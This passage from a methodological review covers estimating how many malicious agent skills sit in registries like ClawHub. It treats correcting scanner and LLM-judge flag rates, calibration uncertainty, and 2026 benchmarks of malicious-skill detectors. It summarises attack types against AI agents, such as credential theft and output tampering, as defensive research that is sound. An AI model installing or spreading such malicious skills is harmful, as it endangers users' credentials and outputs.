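| Total | 1.49 | 1.47 |

With 300 harmless skills, the specificity estimate of 95% is uncertain by about 2.5 points in either direction. Dividing by J gives an uncertainty of 2.9 points in the prevalence, so the 95% interval around the 1% estimate runs from −1.9% to 3.9%. Scanning a hundred times as many skills leaves both limits the same to one decimal place.

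To estimate the prevalence to within half a percentage point, the researchers would need to calibrate the scanner on about 9,900 harmless skills, even if they could scan an unlimited number of skills. To find that many, they would have to label a random sample of about 10,000 skills by hand. Those labels alone would give the prevalence to within 0.2 percentage points, so the scanner would be unnecessary.

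A scanner with a better record is still hard to verify. If it flags none of the 300 harmless skills, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1%, since a scanner with that rate has a 5% chance of flagging none of them. If it then flags 1% of the skills in a registry, every flag could be a false positive.

Small calibration sets are common in medicine too. Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. The test's calibration study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

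### The Santa Clara antibody survey

In April 2020, this problem caused a public dispute about how far Covid-19 had spread. Bendavid and colleagues had recruited 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, through Facebook and tested them for antibodies to the virus. Fifty (1.5%) tested positive. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (Toulis, 2020) uses calibration data in which the test gave 2 false positives among 401 samples without antibodies (0.5%) and 178 correct positives among 197 samples with them. The Rogan–Gladen estimate from these figures is 1.1%.

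Critics pointed out that a false positive rate of 1.5% would produce about 50 positive results even if nobody in the survey had antibodies. The calibration data don't quite rule out that rate, because a test with it would give two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time. By the variance formula, nearly three quarters of the variance in the corrected estimate comes from those 401 samples and about a quarter from the 3,330 people in the survey.

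Bendavid and colleagues first reported a prevalence of 2.75%, with a 95% interval of 2.01% to 3.49%. This was above the raw rate because they gave more weight to participants from under-represented groups, which raised the positive count from 50 to the equivalent of 94. They applied the weights before correcting for test error, so the weighting also magnified any false positives among those participants. In *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, Baxter (2020) repeated the calculation with the correction first and got a wider interval, 1.74% to 3.88%.

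Another weakness of their method was its use of the delta method, which approximates the uncertainty using only small changes around the best estimate. Baxter instead calculated how probable each prevalence was, given the survey and the calibration data, and found a second peak at zero. The delta method cannot detect this peak, which corresponds to the possibility that nearly all the positives were false.

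| Analysis | Weighted to match the county | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bendavid and colleagues, first version | Yes | 2.75% | 2.01% to 3.49% |
| Baxter, all false positive rates equally likely beforehand | Yes | 1.89% | 0.09% to 3.51% |
| Baxter, false positive rate expected to be about 1% | Yes | 2.17% | 0.27% to 3.63% |
| Bendavid and colleagues, revised | Yes | 2.8% | 1.3% to 4.7% |
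| Bendavid and colleagues, revised | No | 1.2% | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Gelman and Carpenter | No | | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Toulis | No | | 0% to 2% |
| Toulis, false positive rate near 0.5% | No | | 0.7% to 1.5% |

The revised estimates appear in *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*. Bendavid and colleagues calculated the unweighted interval with a bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate many times on randomly resampled data. Andrew Gelman and Bob Carpenter used a Bayesian model and got a lower limit less than half of theirs.

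Toulis took a different approach, called partial identification, which gives a range of values compatible with the data instead of a single best estimate. The method tests a grid of combinations of false positive rate, sensitivity and prevalence. For each combination, it calculates how likely every possible set of test results would be, and rejects the combination only if the actual results would be too unusual. Some of the remaining combinations have a prevalence of zero. The method tends to give wide ranges, as Toulis acknowledges, because it keeps a prevalence if even one combination that includes it is not rejected.

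The disagreement is mostly about the false positive rate. If that rate was close to 0.5%, even Toulis's cautious method excludes a prevalence below 0.7%. Toulis favours this narrower range, partly because it was implausible that nobody had been infected in a county of about two million people. That judgment is reasonable, but it is not based on the survey data. None of these methods can correct for recruitment through Facebook, which may have attracted people who suspected they had been ill.

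### Frequentist and Bayesian intervals

A frequentist 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the researchers think before seeing the data. It updates the prior with the survey and calibration results, and the 95% credible interval contains 95% of the resulting probability. The prior gives no probability to impossible prevalences, so the estimate can't be negative.

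Flor and colleagues compared frequentist and Bayesian intervals on about a million simulated data sets. Four traditional frequentist intervals contained the true prevalence much less than 95% of the time. Three treat sensitivity and specificity as known exactly, and the fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own, relies on an approximation that works poorly in small samples. A newer frequentist interval, by Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel, and the Bayesian interval both contained the true prevalence close to 95% of the time and had similar lengths. Whether a method was frequentist or Bayesian therefore mattered less than whether it properly accounted for calibration uncertainty.

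A Spanish antibody survey of 61,075 people shows why that uncertainty matters. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) assumes that 5% of participants tested positive. The test had an estimated sensitivity of 82.1% and an estimated specificity of 100%, with an interval for specificity that extended down to 96.5%. The corrected prevalence is 6.1% if the specificity was 100%, but only 1.9% if it was 96.5%. A prevalence interval that treats the specificity as known to be 100% is too narrow to include the lower figure.

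The simulations are less informative about rare behaviour, because Flor and colleagues drew the true prevalence evenly from 0% to 100%. Their Bayesian model used the same even distribution as its prior. That would be a strange assumption for malicious skills, because it makes a rate above 50% as likely as one below. When the data are weak, such a prior pulls the estimate upward. Researchers who study rare behaviour should therefore show how their results change under other priors, as Baxter did for the false positive rate.

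### Corrections for LLM judges

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups adapted these methods to LLM judges. Most studied how often a model answers correctly or wins a comparison, but the same mathematics applies to the share of outputs that are harmful.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines the Rogan–Gladen estimate with the Lang–Reiczigel interval. The interval adds a few artificial observations to the data, including one correct and one incorrect verdict for each type of calibration item, before computing the three-term variance. This prevents a perfect score on a small calibration set from being treated as certain. For the scanner with 300 harmless and 100 malicious calibration skills, the interval runs from 0% (after truncation) to 3.6%. In simulations with 200 calibration labels and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity,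 the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

Lee and colleagues also derive how to divide a fixed number of calibration labels between cases and non-cases:

Non-cases per case ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

Researchers label a small pilot set to estimate the two error rates, then use the formula to decide how to split the remaining labels. In the running example, the formula gives a split of about 11 harmless skills for each malicious one. With 400 labels, the uncertainty is about ±3.6 points for an even split and ±2.7 points for the 11-to-1 split. The formula uses the flagged share in place of the true prevalence, which is much lower here. The best split is therefore even more lopsided, but it would reduce the uncertainty only slightly further.

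Researchers who have human labels could also use them to estimate the rate directly, without the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth including, assuming that it can process an unlimited number of items. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise than human labels alone only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are below about 85%, it is never more precise. At a true rate of 1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity above about 99.3% to improve on human labels alone.

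Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to beat using human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, was accurate enough to do so on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

#### Prediction-powered inference

Another family of methods estimates the detector's average error directly, without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In prediction-powered inference, researchers label a random sample of the population by hand and run the detector on the same items. They then subtract the detector's average overcount in that sample from the rate it gives for the whole population:

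Estimate = p − (share flagged in labelled sample − share of true cases in labelled sample)

Suppose people label 2,000 randomly chosen skills and find 20 malicious ones, while the scanner flags 117 of the same skills. The scanner overcounts by 97 skills, or 4.85 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 5.85% it flags in the registry gives an estimated malicious rate of 1%.

A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the detector only for an adjustment:

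Estimate = share of true cases in labelled sample + λ × (p − share flagged in labelled sample)

If the labelled sample has a smaller share of flagged skills than the registry, it probably also has slightly too few malicious ones, so the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the detector's flags match the human labels. A useless detector gets a weight near zero, which leaves the human estimate almost unchanged.

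Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive a third estimator from the efficient influence function, a tool for finding the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, the result is simple. Researchers calculate what share of flagged skills and what share of unflagged skills are malicious in the labelled sample, and apply those shares to the whole registry:

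Estimate = p × (malicious share of flagged skills) + (1 − p) × (malicious share of unflagged skills)

In the example, 18 of the 117 flagged skills and 2 of the 1,883 unflagged ones are malicious, which again gives 1%. Chen and colleagues prove that this estimator and an optimally tuned PPI++ are equally precise in large samples. Plain prediction-powered inference is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise. Their variance formulas give the following margins for the running example, with 2,000 randomly chosen skills labelled by humans and 10,000 more checked only by the scanner.

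| Method | 95% margin around the 1% estimate |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.1 points |
| Human labels alone | ±0.44 points |
| Tuned PPI++ or efficient estimator | ±0.41 points |

Both untuned corrections are much worse than ignoring the scanner, and even the best method gains little from it, because most of its flags are false. With a better scanner that had a specificity of 99.9%, the tuned estimator could cut the variance of the human estimate by up to about 80%.

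Chen and colleagues found the same ranking of estimators in Chatbot Arena data, using 10% of the human votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned and efficient estimators, 35 to 44 with plain prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are nearly useless because they cover most of the possible range, from 0 to 100%.

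#### When Rogan–Gladen is the better choice

That ranking holds only if the labelled items are a random sample of the population. Calibration sets for rare behaviour often contain a much higher share of cases than the population does, because a random sample would yield too few. Suppose researchers calibrate the scanner on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless skills, and it flags 900 of the malicious ones and 50 of the harmless ones. The Rogan–Gladen estimate for the registry is still 1%, because the sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. But the scanner undercounts by 2.5 points in the calibration set, so prediction-powered inference gives 8.35%. The efficient estimator gives 14.5%, because it applies the calibration set's rate of nearly 10% malicious among unflagged skills to the registry.

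Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that Rogan–Gladen, unlike the other estimators, stays unbiased when the base rate changes. Chen and colleagues left such changes for future work. The two groups' recommendations therefore differ mainly because they assume different calibration data. The tuned or efficient estimator is better with random human labels from the target population, and Rogan–Gladen is better with a benchmark that has an artificial mix of cases. But Rogan–Gladen requires the benchmark's cases and non-cases to be as easy to classify as those in the population.

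When labels are scarce, researchers can also restrict the judge's error rates to plausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts each error rate to a range calculated from the labelled data. This introduces some bias if the true error rate lies outside the range, but it reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. A version with separate error rates for items the judge was more confident and less confident about reduced it by up to about 30%.

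### Reusing a calibration for another model

With Rogan–Gladen, researchers can save on expensive human labels by measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity on one model's outputs and reusing them for the next model. This works if the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is a case, and not on which model wrote it. PPI++ needs new human labels for each model. If researchers change the judge rather than the model, they can run the new judge on the outputs they have already labelled.

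Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that results when the judge behaves differently on the new model:

Bias = [π × (Se new − Se old) − (1 − π) × (Sp new − Sp old)] / J old

For rare behaviour, 1 − π is close to one, so nearly all the bias comes from the change in specificity. A judge's specificity could fall if, for example, the new model discusses forbidden actions more often without taking them. With a prevalence of 1% and a J of 0.85, a one-percentage-point drop in specificity adds about 1.2 percentage points to the estimate, as in the scanner example.

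Fiedler tested whether a calibration for one model can be reused for another by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. On biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the calibration for Qwen increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

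Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ gave the correct sign but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends that researchers report J for each model and the difference between the two values, with a confidence interval for the difference. A large difference is a clear warning against using one model's calibration for the other, but a small difference is not enough to justify doing so. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero, yet the shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead. J can also stay the same while sensitivity rises and specificity falls by the same amount, so for rare misbehaviour researchers should compare the specificities directly.

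### Correcting a difference between two groups

Often the question is whether one registry or model has a higher rate than another. If the detector has the same error rates on both groups, their flagged shares are:

p₁ = (1 − Sp) + J × π₁

p₂ = (1 − Sp) + J × π₂

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes 1 − Sp, which leaves:

π₁ − π₂ = (p₁ − p₂) / J

In the previous section's comparison of registries, the Cisco scanner flagged 16.74% of skills on ClawHub and 14.04% on Skills.sh, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. The corrected difference depends on the scanner's J.

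| J | Corrected difference |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.0 points |
| 0.7 | 3.9 points |
| 0.5 | 5.4 points |
| 0.3 | 9.0 points |
| 0.1 | 27.0 points |

Xiong and Zhang measured the sensitivity and specificity of ClawHub's own scanners. The highest values they found for each would give a combined J of 0.56, so the upper rows may be optimistic for the Cisco scanner too.

Estimating the difference between two rates takes far less calibration data than estimating a single rate, because the subtraction cancels the term 1 − Sp and the uncertainty it adds. Suppose the Cisco scanner has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%, measured on 100 malicious and 300 harmless skills. The corrected difference between the registries is 5.6 points. The calibration leaves that difference uncertain by only about 1.2 points in either direction, while each registry's corrected rate is uncertain by more than 7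 points.

That precision depends entirely on the assumption of equal error rates. Without it, the difference in flagged shares is:

p₁ − p₂ = J₁ × π₁ − J₂ × π₂ + (Sp₂ − Sp₁)

If the detector has a lower specificity on the first group, the last term can outweigh a true difference in the opposite direction. Suppose 2% of skills are malicious on ClawHub and 4% on Skills.sh, and the Cisco scanner catches 60% of them on both. False positive rates of 15.9% on ClawHub and 12.1% on Skills.sh would produce the shares that the scanner flagged. ClawHub would then appear worse despite having half the malicious share, because its false positive rate is 3.8 points higher. Such a gap is plausible, since ClawHub skills contain scripts much more often.

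*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found signs of the same problem in a study of how models respond to pressure. Six models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists under six kinds of prompt, and an automatic scorer marked whether each answer made an unsupported claim. The scorer's false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, despite a high overall F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity) of 0.916. With only 48 answers per prompt, these differences could be due to chance.

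A direct check on 300 matched sets of answers gave stronger evidence. Expressing confidence in the model's knowledge, compared with a neutral request to reconsider, raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer but only 2.3 points according to the reference labels. The interval for the smaller estimate included zero. The reference labels came from another language model, so they may be wrong as well.

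Crayton also tried a separate Rogan–Gladen correction for each prompt. For a prompt that insisted the invented thing existed, the increase was 11.3 points according to the scorer and 7.0 according to the reference labels. The corrected estimate was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Crayton recommends labelling the same cases under both conditions where possible and comparing those labels directly.

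Registries mostly list different skills, so researchers usually can't match cases in this way and need a separate calibration for each registry. If the specificity is about 88% and they label 300 harmless skills from each registry, their estimate of the difference between the two specificities will be uncertain by about 5 points, almost twice the difference in flagged shares that they want to explain. To reduce that uncertainty to one point, they would need to label about 8,100 harmless skills from each registry.

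## Laboratory tests of detectors on labelled examples

Labelling thousands of skills from every registry takes a lot of work. It is easier to measure a scanner's error rates on a benchmark, a fixed collection of examples that already have labels. The malicious examples give the scanner's sensitivity, which computer scientists usually call recall, and the benign examples give its false positive rate.

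Benchmark builders usually gather malicious and benign examples from different places. Some malicious examples are real skills caught in a registry. Others are harmless skills to which researchers added an attack, or skills written from scratch as attacks. The benign examples tend to come from curated lists, official collections and popular registry listings.

Medical researchers call this a case-control or two-gate design. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) explain in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that such a study estimates sensitivity from the cases and specificity from the controls, but can't directly estimate predictive values. Methodologists advise against using it as the main way to evaluate a test. Hyde and colleagues still used it to study hearing tests for children starting school, because the condition was rare. Benchmark builders face the same difficulty.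 If 0.16% of skills are malicious, they would have to label about 50,000 randomly chosen skills to find 80 malicious ones.

### Three benchmarks from 2026

For *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues collected 400 malicious and 300 benign skills. Half of the malicious skills came from a public malware collection kept by the security company Datadog, and half from *MalSkillBench*, which mixes skills found on ClawHub with generated attacks. *MalSkillBench* also supplied 100 of the benign skills. The other 200 came from a curated list on GitHub, and the team did not independently check them for malice. The researchers used 560 skills to develop their own detector and choose thresholds, and kept the remaining 80 malicious and 60 benign skills for the test.

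*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests whether AI agents resist malicious skills while doing ordinary tasks. The researchers also ran several scanners on the skills used in their 91 malicious and 50 benign tasks. Ten of the malicious tasks use skills from ClawHub. The other 81 use popular harmless skills to which the researchers added attacks.

*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection. It merges material from 13 public sources, including the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed in their sandbox study. After removing duplicates and 34 skills that carried both labels, Wang, Liu and colleagues had 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. In one case of conflicting labels, four records contained the same skill text, two labelled malicious and two benign, possibly because the labels described the tasks around the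 skill.

The table shows selected results. For Wang and colleagues, it uses a random fifth of the benchmark, with 1,501 malicious and 447 benign skills.

| Benchmark | Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco Skill Scanner | 91% (73 of 80) | 55% (33 of 60) |
| | Cisco with a language model | 85% (68 of 80) | 67% (40 of 60) |
| | YARA, a signature matcher | 91% (73 of 80) | 82% (49 of 60) |
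| | The researchers' own pipeline | 85% (68 of 80) | 8% (5 of 60) |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Cisco, static rules | 29% (26 of 91) | 10% (5 of 50) |
| | SkillScan, with a language model | 55% (50 of 91) | 8% (4 of 50) |
| | VirusTotal | 0% (0 of 91) | 0% (0 of 50) |
| | The researchers' own LLM judge | 88% (80 of 91) | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Wang and colleagues | Cisco, local analysers | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| | SkillFortify | 55.3% | 42.1% |
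| | SkillSpector without its language model | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| | Word-frequency model trained on the benchmark | 96.5% | 9.4% |

A detector's precision on a benchmark doesn't apply to a registry with a different base rate. Truong-Le and colleagues' pipeline runs each skill in an isolated environment and uses language models to assess the evidence. In their test, 93% of its flags were correct, but more than half of the test skills were malicious. With the same error rates in a registry where 1% of skills are malicious, about 9% of its flags would be correct.

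### Testing on sources a detector has not seen

Wang and colleagues trained their word-frequency model on 70% of the benchmark and tested it on a random 20%. They then repeated the experiment, this time keeping three whole sources out of the training data and testing the model only on those.

| Test | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 96.5% | 9.4% |
| Similar malicious skills kept on the same side of the split | 94.6% | 8.7% |
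| Split by source | 95.6% | 62.4% |

The model caught nearly as many malicious skills from the new sources, but it also flagged 340 of their 545 benign skills. It passed one benign skill in the random test and flagged the same text in the split by source. The model had apparently learned what harmless skills looked like in its training sources and treated unfamiliar ones as malicious.

Keeping similar malicious skills on the same side of the random split hardly changed the results, so their presence on both sides explains little of the gap. Training and testing on equal numbers of malicious and benign skills lowered the false positive rate on new sources to 43.3%, still far above the random-split figure. The experiment can't isolate a single cause, because the sources differ in how their builders found or made attacks, how they assigned labels, and how many benign skills they included. It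 gives a reason to doubt the 8% false positive rate of Truong-Le and colleagues' pipeline, which they developed and tested on skills from the same sources.

The ready-made scanners were not trained on the benchmark, so any difference between the two tests comes from the examples. On the three held-out sources, the Cisco scanner's sensitivity was 2.5%, compared with 6.5% in the other test, and its false positive rate was 1.1%, compared with 0.4%. SkillFortify's sensitivity was 25.3% and its false positive rate was 49.9%, which gives a Youden's J of −0.25, worse than chance. With the same software and settings, it did better than chance on the skills in the other test.

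### One scanner, three sets of error rates

The Cisco scanner appears in all three studies, but the researchers did not run it in the same way.

| | Truong-Le and colleagues | Zhuang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Default, no language model | Static analyser and signature-style rules, possibly adapted | Local analysers, no language model, one outdated component |
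| Files scanned | Whole skill | Whole package | SKILL.md only |
| What counted as malicious | At least one alert | Reported only as "flagged" | A finding of high or critical severity |
| Malicious examples | Known malware and generated attacks | Mostly attacks added to popular skills | Eleven sources, real and constructed |
| Benign examples | Curated list and *MalSkillBench* | Chosen to resemble the malicious tasks | Skills with good evidence of harmlessness |

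Zhuang and colleagues say that they adapted their rule-based scanners from earlier studies "where possible", so their Cisco result may not apply to the program that Cisco distributes.

The threshold strongly affects both the false positive rate and the sensitivity. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious after a single alert of any severity, which was the best cut-off on their development set. Their summary of alert counts implies that requiring at least two alerts would have cut the false positive rate on the test set from 55% to at most 25%, and the sensitivity from 91% to at most 50%.

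When Wang and colleagues loosened the threshold on their full benchmark to include medium-severity findings, the Cisco scanner's sensitivity rose from 6.4% to 12.7% and its false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 2.5%. Both rates were still far below those of Truong-Le and colleagues, so the threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Scanning only SKILL.md must also contribute, since a scanner can't flag scripts it never receives.

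#### Applying the error rates to ClawHub

In *Context Matters*, the Cisco scanner flagged 2,804 of 16,745 ClawHub skills, or 16.74%. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects this share by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing the result by Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate.

| Error rates from | Calculation | Estimated malicious share of ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | (0.1674 − 0.55) / (0.9125 − 0.55) | −106% |
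| Zhuang and colleagues | (0.1674 − 0.10) / (0.2857 − 0.10) | 36% |
| Wang and colleagues | (0.1674 − 0.004) / (0.065 − 0.004) | 268% |

Two of these estimates are impossible because no true prevalence could have produced the flagged share of 16.74% with either set of error rates. That share is far below the 55% false positive rate that Truong-Le and colleagues measured, and far above the 6.5% sensitivity that Wang and colleagues measured. Neither set of error rates therefore applies to that scanner on that registry.

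Small samples don't explain the mismatch. With 33 false positives among 60 benign skills, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 42% to 67%, well above 16.74%. The interval for sensitivity extends only about 1.3 points on either side of 6.5%. Wang and colleagues' looser threshold would still give a prevalence of 140%, which is impossible.

The estimate of 36% is possible, but there are two reasons to doubt it. It would mean about 6,000 malicious skills, whereas Koi's cumulative count in February was less than 8% of the registry. It also depends on a false positive rate measured on just 50 benign skills, five of which the scanner flagged. The 95% interval for that rate is about 4% to 21%, and across that range the estimate falls from 51% to zero.

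A different threshold may partly explain the impossible results. Holzbauer and colleagues mention a cut-off of high or critical severity for a later step in their analysis, but not for the 16.74%. Researchers who want to correct that figure therefore can't be sure which operating point of the scanner to calibrate.

Even without a benchmark, the flagged share limits what the false positive rate can be. If 1% of ClawHub skills were malicious, the scanner must have flagged between 15.9% of the harmless ones (if it caught every malicious skill) and 16.9% (if it caught none). If 8% were malicious, the range would be 9.5% to 18.2%.

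VirusTotal's results differ even more sharply. Zhuang and colleagues uploaded 141 packages to the public service, each as a single archive, and it flagged none of them. In *Context Matters*, it had flagged 36.20% of the ClawHub skills that had a VirusTotal result. ClawHub may have used VirusTotal differently.

### Spectrum bias

A medical test can look better in a validation study than in practice. In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described one cause, now known as spectrum bias, in which the patients in the study are easier to classify than the people who later take the test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that patients in case-control studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, while unusually healthy controls inflate specificity. It cites a review of 184 accuracy studies in which the case-control design overstated diagnostic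 performance threefold compared with cohort studies.

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured the effect directly, using blood from a random sample of residents of Tirschenreuth, a district in Germany. They compared several antibody tests on 856 samples against a reference standard, a neutralisation test, which measures how well a person's blood stops a harmless stand-in for the coronavirus from infecting cells. Then they removed the 241 samples with intermediate neutralisation values, leaving only clear positives and clear negatives, and recalculated the results.

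Sensitivity rose for all four main antibody tests, while specificity barely changed. One test had detected 85.3% of the positive samples and gained nearly ten percentage points. Another rose about seven points to 100%. The smallest gain was two points, for a test that had already detected 97.2%. These inflated results closely matched the accuracy figures from the manufacturers, who had validated early tests on patients with symptoms, some of them in hospital.

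Case mix has this effect because overall sensitivity is an average over kinds of cases, weighted by how common each kind is. The false positive rate is a similar average over kinds of harmless items. Suppose a scanner flags 2% of ordinary harmless skills and 50% of legitimate security tools, and catches 90% of malicious skills. In a registry where 1% of skills are malicious and 10% of the harmless ones are security tools, its false positive rate is 6.8% and it flags 7.6% of all skills. The estimated prevalence therefore depends on which harmless examples the benchmark includes.

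| Benign examples in the benchmark | Measured false positive rate | Estimated prevalence (true value 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| No security tools | 2% | 6.4% |
| One tenth security tools, as in the registry | 6.8% | 1% |
| Half security tools | 26% | −29% |

All three false positive rates are correct for the examples that produced them. The scanner and its threshold are the same in every row.

#### Malware samples, constructed attacks and security tools

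Collections of famous malware contain only attacks that somebody has already caught, and scanner developers may have written rules with those attacks in mind, so scanners probably have higher sensitivity on these collections than on new attacks. The collections can also be repetitive. For example, most of the malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench* used the same delivery method.

Testing on constructed attacks can make a detector's measured sensitivity too low or too high. Zhuang and colleagues scanned about 13,300 ClawHub skills and found that a few types of harm dominated. They spread their 91 malicious tasks across 16 types because, they state, they favoured coverage over estimating prevalence. If a scanner is best at the common types, their benchmark will understate its sensitivity on ClawHub. Measured sensitivity can be too high if the generator leaves traces in the text that make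 the attacks easier to detect. Wang and colleagues found such traces in 1,771 of their 9,740 skills. With the traces removed, the word-frequency model's false positive rate on new sources was still 62.4%, so the traces were not the main cause of that failure.

For rare misbehaviour, the choice of benign examples matters more. Wang and colleagues started with 48,217 candidate skills and kept only 2,251 with at least moderate evidence that they were harmless. This filtering makes the labels more trustworthy, but it may exclude many of the ambiguous skills that cause false positives in a real registry. The researchers acknowledge that they prioritised confidence in the labels over a realistic mix.

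Zhuang and colleagues instead chose benign tasks that need the same powerful capabilities as the malicious ones, such as controlling a browser or connecting to outside services. When Wang and colleagues trained their word-frequency model on the other sources and tested it on skills from *AgentTrap*, it flagged 93% of the benign skills and only 67% of the malicious ones. A benchmark with many benign lookalikes is a hard test of whether a detector can tell attacks from legitimate work, but it will overstate the false positive rate in a registry of mostly simple skills.

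Real registries also contain lookalikes. One of the five false positives from Truong-Le and colleagues' pipeline was a research tool that used an access key for its own service and came with a standard installation command. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, the library's maintainers had reported the same kind of false alarm from a different scanner. One of that scanner's rules for risky combinations of skills treated nearly every data-reading skill in the library as part of a possible "relay chain".

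### Comparing detectors and finding blind spots

Benchmarks still let researchers compare detectors on the same examples, which published registry scans rarely do. In the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, YARA and the default Cisco scanner each caught 73 malicious skills, but Cisco produced 33 false positives and YARA produced 49. Cisco was therefore the better choice for that mix of skills, whatever the base rate. Adding a small language model to the Cisco scanner made it miss more malicious skills and produce more false positives.

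Zhuang and colleagues found that scanners using a language model caught more malicious packages than rule-based scanners, with fewer false positives. The two rule-based scanners caught 26 and 31 of the 91 malicious packages, with five and seven false positives. The three that used a language model caught between 44 and 80, with two to four false positives. The researchers' own judge scored highest, but its prompt drew partly on their analysis of plausible attacks, which gave it an advantage on attacks they had designed themselves. The other two language-model scanners did not have this advantage and still did better than the rule-based ones.

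Benchmarks also measure what a detector misses. A low flag rate on a registry could mean that few skills are malicious or that the scanner misses most of them, and the scan alone isn't enough to tell which. On labelled attacks, Wang and colleagues found that SkillFortify caught 81.5% of those aimed at passwords and other credentials, but only 25.8% of those that tamper with an agent's output. A registry scan with SkillFortify would therefore provide little evidence about how common output tampering is. The difference in detection rates can't be attributed to attack type alone, because different types came mainly from different sources.

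### Building a benchmark for prevalence

A benchmark for estimating prevalence would need to draw its examples from the registry being studied, at a stated date, and record each skill's chance of selection. Researchers can sample some groups more heavily than others if they weight the results to correct for it. Einhauser and colleagues tested nearly all the people with a positive result on any of three antibody tests, and a similar number of those with only negative results. They then weighted each person so that the sample matched the 4,185 participants in the full survey.

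The weights make a large difference. Suppose researchers label 300 of the 2,804 ClawHub skills that the Cisco scanner flagged and 300 of the 13,941 that it didn't. They find 60 malicious skills in the flagged group and three in the other. Each flagged skill in the sample represents about nine in the registry, and each unflagged one represents about 46.

| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
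| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 14% |

The sample contains far too many flagged skills, which inflates both rates unless the skills are weighted. The unflagged group contained only three malicious skills, and one more or one fewer would change the sensitivity estimate by several percentage points.

The reference labels have to use the same definition of misbehaviour as the prevalence estimate, and the sample has to keep its difficult cases. Xiong and Zhang came close to this design. They grouped real ClawHub listings by which scanners had flagged them, and grouped unflagged ones by how much access the skill seemed to have. Their annotators could answer that the evidence was insufficient, and did not treat a powerful capability alone as a reason for a flag. But the sample came from only 276 of 61,990 listings because every file had to match an archive from March,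 which excluded skills that were new or had changed since then.

Researchers should run the detector on the benchmark exactly as they run it on the registry. Publishing results at several thresholds would help others whose scans used a different threshold. Publishing separate error rates for each type of skill would let others reweight the benchmark to match another registry, provided that the detector's error rates within each type are similar on both.

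A random sample will usually contain too few malicious skills to measure sensitivity well. Researchers can add confirmed cases from the same registry, but should use them only for the sensitivity estimate and treat copies from one campaign as a single group. Most of the labelling effort should still go to randomly chosen skills, since specificity matters more than sensitivity when malicious skills are rare.

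## Running several detectors on the same items

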